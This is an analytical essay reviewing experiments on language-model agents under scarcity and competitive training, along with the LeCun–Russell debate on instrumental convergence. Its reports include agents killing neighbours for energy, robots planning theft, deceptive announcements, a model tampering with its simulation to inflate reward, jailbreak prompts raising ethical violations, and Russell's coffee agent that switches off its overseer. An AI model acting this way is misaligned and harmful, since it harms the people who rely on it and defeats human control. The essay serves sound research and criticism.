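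When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared energy without being told to. A harsher test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps, and killing the other roughly doubles that. A separate test prompted an agent to fetch treasure from the north, either along a safe path or through a poison area described in the prompt as deadly. The table gives percentages of trials.

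| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
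| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami's results do not fully support their claim that aggression emerged only in larger models, with attack rates above 80 percent. Only GPT-4o passed 80 percent. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Obedience fell from 100 to 33 percent in three models, and three others always obeyed.

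The published averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so the 83 percent attack rate means five trials out of six. The "game" prompt added one sentence casting the agent as a player in a simulation game, and with it GPT-4o attacked in one trial out of six. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large between the two conditions would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

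A survival instinct should show up in both tests, but the models rank differently in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials, yet always walked into the poison when asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, but usually refused to enter the poison. Refusal also may not show a survival instinct, because an agent might reason that whoever sent it does not want it dead.

### Attacking from a position of strength

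*Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, by Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, describes a later Sugarscape in which wealth helps decide fights. A fighter's power is its sugar plus a random number between 0 and 1. The winner takes all the loser's sugar, and the loser dies. An attacker with at least one unit more than its neighbour therefore always wins, and one with half a unit less wins one time in eight. The agents cannot see their neighbours' sugar, yet they attacked more readily when they happened to have more of it.

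Moroni and colleagues call this combat rationality, but it may not require an agent to judge its neighbour. An agent knows its own reserve, and one with a large reserve probably has more than its neighbour. The same pattern would appear if well-supplied agents simply attacked more.

Each agent also inherited a number, its "gene", and was told in its prompt that a wider gap between two agents' genes makes aggression more likely. The gap had almost no effect on how often agents attacked, explaining less than 0.1 percent of the variation in their decisions, although they chose their fights more carefully against dissimilar neighbours.

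All these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and agents using that model never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's trials. Perhaps they fought here because the prompt mentioned aggression. But each run also began with 50 agents and lasted up to 200 steps, which gave them far more chances to fight.

### A robot servant in a famine

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a robot servant, its human owner and another human in an isolated town. Language models controlled the robot. The paper is inconsistent about how the human characters made decisions, describing them as rule-based in one passage and as run by GPT-4o in another. Everyone started with 15 units of food and had no way to get more. A character needed three units a day to stay healthy and would die after a single day without food.

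The prompt made avoiding death the top priority, described food as a zero-sum game, and included the suggestion that a character could rob or steal if morality were set aside. Even so, no robot stole or hurt anyone in the three main runs per model. An automated judge counted an average of 4.3 ethical violations per run for DeepSeek-R1, mostly spying, such as watching the owner for a chance to get extra food. The average was 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.3 for o4-mini, and zero for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo.

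These robots died after 1.3 to 3.3 days on average, with 8 to 12 units of food uneaten, because they failed to eat what they had rather than because food was scarce. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models generated false information about the food supply, which sometimes disrupted the game.

They then created a real shortage, with no food for the robot, 10 units for its owner and 100 for the other human, and collected ten first-day plans from each model. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, 17 of them thefts, while o4-mini's contained two and DeepSeek-V3's none. Adding a prompt about ethics eliminated all the violations. In another experiment, where the program fed starving characters automatically, a jailbreak prompt (text written to get round a model's safety training) raised the number of violations from zero to between 181 and 244 per model. GPT-4o, which had no violations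 before, had the most.

### Crowding out without violence

An agent can also deprive others without attacking them. The El Farol bar problem, published by the economist Brian Arthur in 1994, concerns a bar that is pleasant only if not too many people go. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives language models a version in which N agents each choose whether to request a unit from a system that can supply C units per round. If no more than C agents ask, those that asked gain a point and the rest lose one. If more than C ask, the system overloads, and those that asked lose a point while the rest gain one.

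Mori and Johnson ran 43 games with three or four language-model agents and compared the results with a baseline in which each agent requests a unit at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. Average demand in the baseline therefore equals capacity. With four agents and two units, each baseline agent makes a request half the time, and three or more request at once, overloading the system, in 31.25 percent of rounds. Small models overloaded the system in 53.8 percent of rounds and large models in 72.5 percent.

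The explanation they propose is that models reason alike from the same recent history and so act together. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, and each asks with probability p, the variance of total demand is

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If four agents each independently request one unit of a resource with probability 0.5, the variance of total demand is 1. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair of agents' requests raises the variance to 2.5, so demand is more often far above or far below capacity.

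The personality that researchers wrote into each agent's prompt mattered at least as much. Three cautious agents sharing one unit overloaded it in 25.0 percent of rounds, about the same as the 25.9 percent expected from random requests. Three optimists, whose prompt included the expectation that the bar would not be too crowded, overloaded it in 89.0 percent. This was mostly because they requested the unit too often, which can cause overloads even if the agents' requests are not correlated. Mori and Johnson also note that their games with large and small models differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap.

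The "tribes" in the study are statistical clusters. The researchers sorted 154 agents by behaviour into three types, which they named Opportunistic, Aggressive and Conservative. The agents could not communicate and did not know one another's identities, and two members of a "tribe" may have played in different games. One of the overload figures also looks wrong. Overloading a capacity of two units takes at least three of the four agents, so if overloads occurred in 72.5 percent of rounds, the average agent took part in one in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the four-player games with large models fell into the Aggressive cluster, whose members took part in an overload in 21 percent of rounds on average. If these were the same games, the two figures cannot both be right.

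Johnson then removed the words. Each of his seven agents ran a small, older model that received only digits, the number of requests in recent rounds, and predicted the next one. From this prediction the program calculated the probability x that there would be room, and the agent requested a unit with probability

px + (1 − p)(1 − x)

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and one with p = 0 does the opposite. He varied the capacity from 1 to 6 and ran the groups of mixed models from 20 random starts of 500 rounds each.

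When capacity (C) was less than about half the number of agents (N), random requests at the rate C/N caused the fewest overloads. Identical models that adjusted their dispositions by trial and error did worst, because all seven could end up acting alike. Mixed models without learning fell in between. Above that level of capacity, mixed models that learned did best, with almost no overload.

Johnson's tribes are real groups with rules for loyalty and defection, though his program imposed those rules on the agents. The agents typically split into groups of three, three and one, which limits how many can rush in together. In a version with 15 agents, adding tribes cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40 percent of the population, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67 percent.

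He compares the results to *Lord of the Flies* because some agents did best when the group did worst. With one unit of the resource for seven agents, the system overloaded 91.5 percent of the time, while the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 percent of rounds. But a request wins only when the system isn't overloaded, which was true at most 8.5 percent of the time. The winners must have earned most of their points by staying away, so this is poor evidence that a tribe seized the resource.

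### False threats over a shrinking biosphere

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty GPT-5-mini agents build industry and armies that use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. Agents can also attack each other. For example, an army of 8 units that attacks an army of 5 is left with 3 and takes up to 3 units of the loser's industry. The prompt includes the false claim that agents can restore the biosphere.

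Agents could announce whom they planned to attack next. The share of false announcements was 44 percent when agents had no permission to lie and 65 percent when they did. Most were bluffs (a threatened attack that never came) or diversions (an attack on someone other than the named target). Only 0.4 to 2 percent were promises of peace followed by an attack.

Bhandary and colleagues count any mismatch between what an agent announces and what it does as a lie. An agent that threatened a neighbour but dropped the plan when the neighbour rearmed would count as a liar. The 44 percent figure therefore measures unreliable announcements, an unknown share of which were deceptive.

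Information had a larger effect on violence. Agents that could see their neighbours' holdings attacked almost three times as often as those that could not. Agents attacked less when they learned how little of a small biosphere remained, with 223 attacks per run instead of 284.

### Scarcity or a story about scarcity

Agents in Gathering learned to shoot from scratch, whereas language models are trained on text that includes many accounts of shipwrecks, famines and wars. A prompt in which two starving characters can kill each other for energy resembles the start of such a story, and one likely continuation is a killing. In the Masumori and Ikegami trials, one agent sent its victim a message ending "No hard feelings" before attacking.

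Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing. They still call it evidence of genuine survival instincts, but leave open whether the models have formed goals or are matching patterns.

A prompt can also make agents rivals. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes agents whose prompt stressed their own survival and reproduction but did not ask for aggression. In one run, one of these agents classed another of its own type as a reproductive competitor and attacked it first. The victim kept trying to arrange joint hunts, and a coalition of moral agents later killed the isolated attacker.

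The rival explanation is that the models work out from the rules that killing pays. That is true in the trials without food, but only for an agent that values its own continuation, and the prompt never states such a value. Several checks could help separate the explanations:

- Neutral wording would describe the same rules without death, hunger or energy. If attacks continued, the story would be a less likely cause.
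- Renamed actions would turn "attack" into something like "option 3", with the same consequences.
- Different models would show whether the behaviour is general or belongs to one developer's training.
- Many repeated runs would show how much is chance.

A further check is to change the scarcity and leave the wording alone. The studies ran these checks unevenly.

| Study | Change in scarcity | Change in wording | Models | Runs per setting |
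|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | none in the two-agent trials | "game" sentence, other phrases for attacking | 8 | 6 |
| Moroni and colleagues | six sugar levels | none | 1 | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | equal or very unequal food | jailbreak and ethics prompts | 5 | 3, or 10 for first-day plans |
| Mori and Johnson | two capacities, not matched | six personalities | 6 | 43 in total |
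| Johnson | six capacities | digits only | 6 | 20 |
| Bhandary and colleagues | six biosphere sizes | permission to lie, more information | 1 | 1 in the first survey |

None of these experiments used a neutral name for attacking. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" and with "attack" alone. They report similar behaviour but give no figures, and all three phrases describe violence. Johnson used the most neutral input, digits, and found that models can overload a resource without any story, but his agents could not attack.

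Studies that changed only scarcity found no consistent rise in hostility. In *ALYMPICS* (2023), an early simulation where agents bid money for a resource they needed to survive, scarcity raised the winning bids and left fewer survivors. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the jobs that let agents earn energy. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but the three small models lasted to the end, and two agents did better than before.

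*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that trading agents low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message. If 10 percent of other agents' messages were misaligned, the rate for low-stock agents would be about 15 percent. When other AI judges labelled the messages, the odds ratio fell to between 1.10 and 1.36, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

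Imitation doesn't fully explain the results either. Models from different developers were presumably trained on many of the same stories, yet five of the eight in the Masumori and Ikegami trials never attacked. Later training to follow instructions and avoid harm probably determines which story a model continues. The evidence so far suggests that a prompt describing hunger can trigger aggression in some models, depending on its wording and the model's training.

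### Whether imitation makes a difference

A robbery does the same damage to people who rely on such agents whether the agent wanted the goods or imitated a character who did. Prompts in real use also mention rivals, shortages and deadlines, so they can lead a model to imitate the same stories. Sensitivity to wording makes the danger harder to measure, because a model may be less aggressive in a test that looks like a game than it would be elsewhere. GPT-4o was more peaceful after the "game" sentence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often.

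Because of the same sensitivity, these results are weak evidence of ambition, as are the votes of Rehm's fishermen. Ambition should also appear when survival is not at stake. GPT-4o's attacks nearly vanished with the added sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not, but three attacks in six trials are too few to establish a stable trait, and neither model could gain anything from killing except more time.

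The longer runs by Masumori and Ikegami, with food on the map and up to 60 agents, come closer to testing for ambition. GPT-4o agents occasionally attacked in these runs too, but the published results do not separate hungry attackers from well-fed ones. Agents could reproduce only while the population was below 60, so killing a neighbour could also make room for offspring. A clearer test would give an agent a secure supply of energy, remove the population limit, and check whether the agent still spent energy to eliminate or control its neighbours.

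## Language models trained to beat one another

Some researchers have used the result of a contest to change the language model itself, or a strategy that the model writes down. This work comes closest to the training of the apple-gathering agents.

### Correct answers and beaten rivals

A developer who wants a model to reason better usually gives it problems with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer a, and a program compares a with the correct answer a*:

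r = 1 if a = a*, otherwise 0

Training then makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. A model's reward doesn't fall when another model solves the same problem, so this method gives it no reason to hinder other models. But in a zero-sum game, a model can earn more by making its opponent do worse.

Published work up to 2026 has mostly rewarded task outcomes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) says that developers train today's agents from a single-agent perspective, as if other agents were a fixed part of the surroundings. As a real case of what this can miss, it describes crawlers that competed to collect training data from small code-hosting sites and sent so much traffic that some sites went down. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) adds that models learn mainly from prompts written by human users.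 Interest in training models against one another is growing, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games. AI companies keep many details of their training private, so their practice may differ.

### Self-play on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on the text games tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player holds one of three cards and can check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade five resources that they value differently. Such trades can leave both players richer, but the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so a player gains nothing by enriching the other unless it helps to win.

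One model plays both sides, and its prompt says which side it is on. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move. When the game ends, the program computes

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, A = R − b

where R is the player's reward and b is a running average of what that side earns in that game. Training makes the player's text more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, for example, a win counts as about 0.6 and a loss as about −1.4. The correction keeps the model from getting credit for the advantage of moving first. Without it, the models stopped writing out any reasoning, and their score on maths problems crashed from 35 to 12 percent.

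After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues gave the models eight standard tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. They also fine-tuned copies of the models by training them further on 25,000 games won by a stronger model. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
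| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained the most, while the other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on maths problems did slightly better than the games, raising the smallest Qwen model to 46.0. Self-play after that training raised it to 48.1, so the games seem to teach something that the problems do not.

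The improvement depended on an opponent that kept getting better. Liu and colleagues also trained the smallest model at poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its average on the eight tests ended at 33.4, slightly below where it started. The same model trained by self-play on poker alone reached 43.4. The model trained against Gemini had presumably learned to exploit that opponent's habits, the weakness the StarCraft league was built to avoid.

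Liu and colleagues tested the models' reasoning and skill at games, but not whether they had become greedier, more hostile or less honest. One result relevant to honesty comes from a game called Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions. The smallest Qwen model won 49.6 percent of these games against Gemini-2.0-Flash before self-play and 84.0 percent afterwards, although it had never practised this game. But a version of the model with ordinary instruction training already won 75.5 percent, and the win rate combines skill at lying with skill at detecting lies. The game also rewards deception, so a high win rate is weak evidence that the model would deceive someone who had not agreed to play.

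### Learning greed where both could gain

Piche and colleagues studied three multi-round, two-player games in which the models could cooperate. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about it. In another, called Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls, and both can see what each item is worth to each player. Each player asks for a number of items, and if together they ask for more than there are, the program divides the items in proportion to the requests.

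In an example with invented numbers, this works like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 points to Ann and 1 to Ben, and a book is worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Ben. If each asks only for the items they value most, each earns 100 points. If both ask for everything, each gets five hats and five books, worth 55 points. If Ann asks for everything and Ben only for books, she gets all the hats and half the books, worth 105 points, while he gets 50.

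The third game, Trust-and-Split, hides how much each player values the items and lets the players send each other a message before they ask for items. The value depends on a private hand of rock-paper-scissors, and the program reveals both hands after each round, so a player can check whether the other told the truth.

Piche and colleagues trained several open models on these games, and each model learned only from its own reward. To judge how good a model's choices were, they ran several games with the same random events and compared each result with the average of the others. Nobody had instructed the models to be selfish, and their earlier training had inclined them to cooperate, but in all three games their average reward moved to the level that greedy play produces. The greedy models could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, which cooperated too readily when it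 ran with little reasoning. Small networks trained from scratch on the Prisoner's Dilemma had also ended up defecting in the 1990s, and the language models' general knowledge of human cooperation did not prevent the same result.

The researchers restored cooperation by changing the learning rule. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than expected. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to the player's own advantage, A¹. The method they adapted, Advantage Alignment, uses

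A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ

where A²ₜ is the other player's advantage at time t, the sum runs over earlier times k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and a generous move costs the player 1 and brings the other 3. If the player's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, and training encourages generosity. If they add up to −2, the total is −4 and training discourages it. The player therefore learns to be generous when things have been going well for it and to stop when they have not.

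Models trained this way earned more together and resisted exploitation, even by a greedy model that kept learning against them. But the method requires access to the other player's rewards during training, which companies with competing agents might not share. Prompts can also produce cooperation without training. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) got agents bidding for a shared resource to cooperate, but they told the agents in the prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone and instructed them to punish exploiters.

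### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over an audience. Each task started from a real text: a listing for an electronics product, a candidate's biography or a news article. The model wrote two messages about it, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini from short character sketches, commented on both messages and each picked one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments.

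In training, the model therefore competes only against another of its own drafts. No second agent learns to respond to it. The scarce resource is the audience's choice, since the audience can pick only one draft.

El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new texts per market. Trained with text feedback, Llama won 55.9 percent of the sales choices, 54.9 percent of the votes and 52.4 percent of the likes. Qwen won 50.5, 53.0 and 57.5 percent.

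They used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback. The last two show the average relative change over both models and both training methods for two simulated audiences. One audience was described by character sketches and the other only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city.

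| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after | Change, character sketches | Change, demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | +25.4% | 0.0% |
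| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 | +71.1% | +9.2% |

For the first audience, harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and category. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the listing did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. In the one exception, Llama produced less disinformation on social media after training and still won more likes.

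The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7 percent rise in deception. Some of the large relative changes also start from small counts. When Qwen was trained on winning messages alone, its misrepresentation rose 57 percent, from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and its sales barely increased.

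The flags are crude. GPT-4o counted any number missing from the source text as disinformation, and phrases such as "the system is broken" as populism. People who labelled 100 examples mostly agreed with its flags, but it missed some encouragement of unsafe acts.

The use of simulated audiences weakens the evidence for the harms more than the evidence for the gains. The trained models also won over the demographic audience, but disinformation in elections did not rise on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the effect on populism and misrepresentation is robust and that the other effects depend on how the audience is specified. They tested real people only on sales. Participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in simulation. Only 38 people made these choices, but the statistical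 test treated the choices as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. El and Zou also note that real users may know enough to penalise invented facts.

The study has no comparison model fine-tuned on randomly chosen drafts, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's earlier habits. Even if the contest caused the whole increase, the models learned what this particular audience liked. An audience that checked claims against the listing might have taught the same models to be more accurate.

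### Strategies written as programs

Competition can also change a written strategy while the model's weights stay fixed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* comes close to this in versions of Gathering and Cleanup with ten agents. A model writes a program that controls an agent, gets feedback on its performance and revises it three times. One version of the feedback gives only the average reward per agent, and the other adds the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with definitions. The instruction in both versions is to maximise reward. The table shows the group's reward per step.

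| Game and model | First program | Reward only | Reward and group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The group measures helped mainly in Cleanup, where an agent loses a point for cleaning the river. Average reward can be the same whether too few or too many agents clean, but the two problems need opposite corrections. Sustainability drops when too few clean, because the apples run out, and equality drops when too many do, because the remaining agents take most of the harvest. Models given these measures could tell which way to adjust, and they wrote programs that sent out more cleaners as the river got dirtier. The advantage was measured over only three runs per setting, and the ranges of results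 overlapped.

In Gathering, one program written with the group measures assigned each agent the apples nearest to it and never fired the beam. A program written from reward alone also divided the map, but it chased wounded opponents and fired at close range. All ten agents ran the same program and the score was their average, so attacking copies of itself could not raise the program's score. The prompt may have encouraged fighting, since it referred to the other agents as "rivals" and included a ready-made function for exploitative actions.

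Because the score was an average, cooperation was the best way to do the assigned task. A competitive version would score each program on its own harvest against programs written by other models. The simulation by Willis and colleagues was partly competitive, since users copied whichever assistant earned more. Good results on group measures also do not guarantee good conduct. Given an adversarial prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 found five ways to tamper with the simulation its programs ran in, which raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measured social results.

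### Whether the behaviour carries over

Reasoning habits carry over from games to maths, though unevenly. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 answers to maths problems. The trained models worked through cases one by one in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the maths answers. They calculated expected values in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the maths answers, since few maths problems require it.

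There is much less evidence on social behaviour. El and Zou tested their models on new products, candidates and news stories, but only within the same three markets. Piche and colleagues report greed in the games the models trained on, but a model that learned to ask for every hat in one of those games may still share a lake fairly in a different one.

Studies of other kinds of training suggest that wider effects are possible. In a 2025 study cited by El and Zou, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, and the models then behaved harmfully or deceptively in other areas as well. Turner and colleagues produced the effect by training only a very small add-on to a model's weights. But competitive training might have a weaker effect or none, because the examples in those studies were unsafe, while a winning poker hand or an ordinary sales pitch is harmless.

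A direct test would put the greedy models from the splitting games into the shared fishery without further training. Because any fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, they should be compared with models rewarded for the players' combined score, a version of the training that Piche and colleagues also describe. If the greedy models emptied the lake sooner, they would have learned something that carries over beyond the three games they were trained on. The test should also include tasks with nothing to compete for, such as helping a user plan a budget, to see whether the models still tried to gain at someone's expense. It would take little computing time by the standards of the field, since a single fine-tuning run in El and Zou's study took one or two hours on one graphics processor. Piche and colleagues have also released their code.

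## Which pressures behind human ambition these environments contain

The evolutionary explanation of human ambition depends on six conditions: people compete for a resource, gains compound, rank is visible and brings rewards, winners leave more descendants, surroundings vary, and the value of having more does not level off early. No training design includes all six.

| Pressure | Orchard games | Chicken Coop | Capture the Flag | Hide-and-seek and StarCraft | Prompted language models | Language models trained by contest |
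|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested resource | apples | points in each pairing | the win | the win, and resources in StarCraft | fish, energy or money, described in words | wins, items or an audience's choice |
| Gains that compound | skill only | learned rank only | skill and motives | wealth, within a StarCraft match | wealth, within some runs | skill only |
| Visible rank that pays | no | yes | no | no | only if the rules assign it | no |
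| More descendants for winners | only with evolved motives | no | yes | no | only where users copy one another | no |
| Varied surroundings | little | no | one game | many layouts or opponents, one goal | little in the game, much in the training text | up to three games |
| No early ceiling | until the reset | no | for skill | for skill | rarely | for skill |

### What each design supplies

All the designs give agents something to compete for, but competition does not always change the agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the harms that groups of AI agents could cause, distinguishes competitive pressure from selection pressure, which requires that the competitors can adapt. In GovSim, agents playing fishermen compete for fish, but the model that controls them stays the same even after they empty the lake.

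Scarcity can cause trouble without any of the other five conditions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded the system with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

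In the orchard games, the apples an agent gathers are worth nothing after the reset. Letting agents keep them would change little, because their discount factor makes a reward a full episode away worth almost nothing. With the discount factor of 0.998 used in hide-and-seek, a reward 1,000 steps away would still be worth about 14% of an immediate one.

An agent keeps its skills when the environment resets, as the first agent to hold the rich corner of the commons map did. But it cannot spend or lend them as people do with wealth, or use them to hire guards.

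Wealth helps an agent win more wealth in two of the designs. In the Sugarscape of Moroni and colleagues, having sugar helps an agent win fights, and winning brings it more sugar, but the model does not learn from winning. StarCraft agents do learn, but their wealth compounds only within a match.

Chicken Coop is the only design in which agents earn a rank that others recognise and that brings them rewards. Borah's kings got their position from the rules. In the StarCraft league, a stronger agent met harder opponents rather than deference. None of the designs contains prestige in the human sense. Willis and colleagues' simulated users copy whoever earns more, but the user they copy gains nothing from it.

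Whether winners leave more descendants depends on what counts as a generation. Hammond and colleagues compare the training of a single network to the development of a single organism. On that comparison, the 40 million training steps in Gathering are one lifetime, and the aggression is more like a habit that one animal picked up than an instinct of its species. Capture the Flag and the orchard games with evolved motives add something like inheritance. So does a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Hammond and colleagues, in which language-model agents played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. The same kind of selection led to different results depending on the model. Groups running on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout, GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups were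 often below 60 percent.

Selection also happens outside the simulations. Developers, customers and regulators choose which models to use, copy or ban, and Hammond and colleagues liken these choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. Prompted language models also have an indirect link to human evolution, because they learned from text written by people whose ancestors faced all six pressures. Hammond and colleagues warn that models may pick up human habits of thought from this text, such as the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

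Varied environments favour a general drive only if the way to get ahead keeps changing. Hide-and-seek varies the positions of walls and boxes, but hiding is always rewarded, so a good rule for hiding is enough. The self-play of Liu and colleagues comes closer, because tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation share little except the reward for winning. However, a model can learn the three games separately without developing a general drive to win.

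In Gathering, agents don't get full, so apples keep their value throughout an episode. In StarCraft, a win counts as 1 however large the winner's empire is, so an agent has no reason to own more than it needs to win. It does have a reason to keep getting better, because its opponents keep improving.

### Whether domination needs an evolved drive

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that machines lack the evolutionary history that made humans domineering. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence doesn't supply the goal. In animals, natural selection did, by building the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous system. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain dominance, which is why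 people confuse the two. AI did not go through natural selection, so they expect it to have no survival instinct and to serve whatever goals people set.

They support this by comparing male and female Asian elephants. Females live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence does not explain the difference. The example suggests that competition for something scarce does, and a designer can build such competition into training.

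LeCun has kept to this view. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he wrote on social media that the drive to dominate varies between people and has nothing to do with intelligence. At a conference in India in February 2026, he said that humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he added that machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired that desire into them, which he said people would not do.

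This leaves out what a system can learn without anyone intending it. The designers put tagging on the list of possible rewards for Capture the Flag agents, and selection for winning then doubled how much the agents valued it, though nobody had decided that it should.

Critics also doubt that an AI would need a drive to dominate in order to dominate. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun's post, points out that even animals often dominate as a means to an end, such as getting food or mates. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of the exchange that followed the 2019 article, includes a similar, earlier point by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal.

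*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes Russell's example of an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the agent's best policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, although it has no desire for power and no survival instinct.

This is strictly true only if pressing the button has no drawback. Suppose the coffee is k steps away and worth 1, the human switches off the agent with probability p, and pressing the button takes one extra step. If the agent ignores the button, its expected reward is γ^k(1 − p), where γ is the discount factor. If it presses the button, its expected reward is γ^(k+1). Pressing is better only when p is greater than 1 − γ, which is 1 percent when γ = 0.99.

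Gathering is a working version of Russell's example, with apples in place of coffee and a beam in place of the button. Without an evolved instinct, its agents learned by trial and error to remove a rival when doing so increased their reward. This counts against LeCun and Zador's reassurance, although it is consistent with their claim that intelligence alone does not create a desire to dominate.

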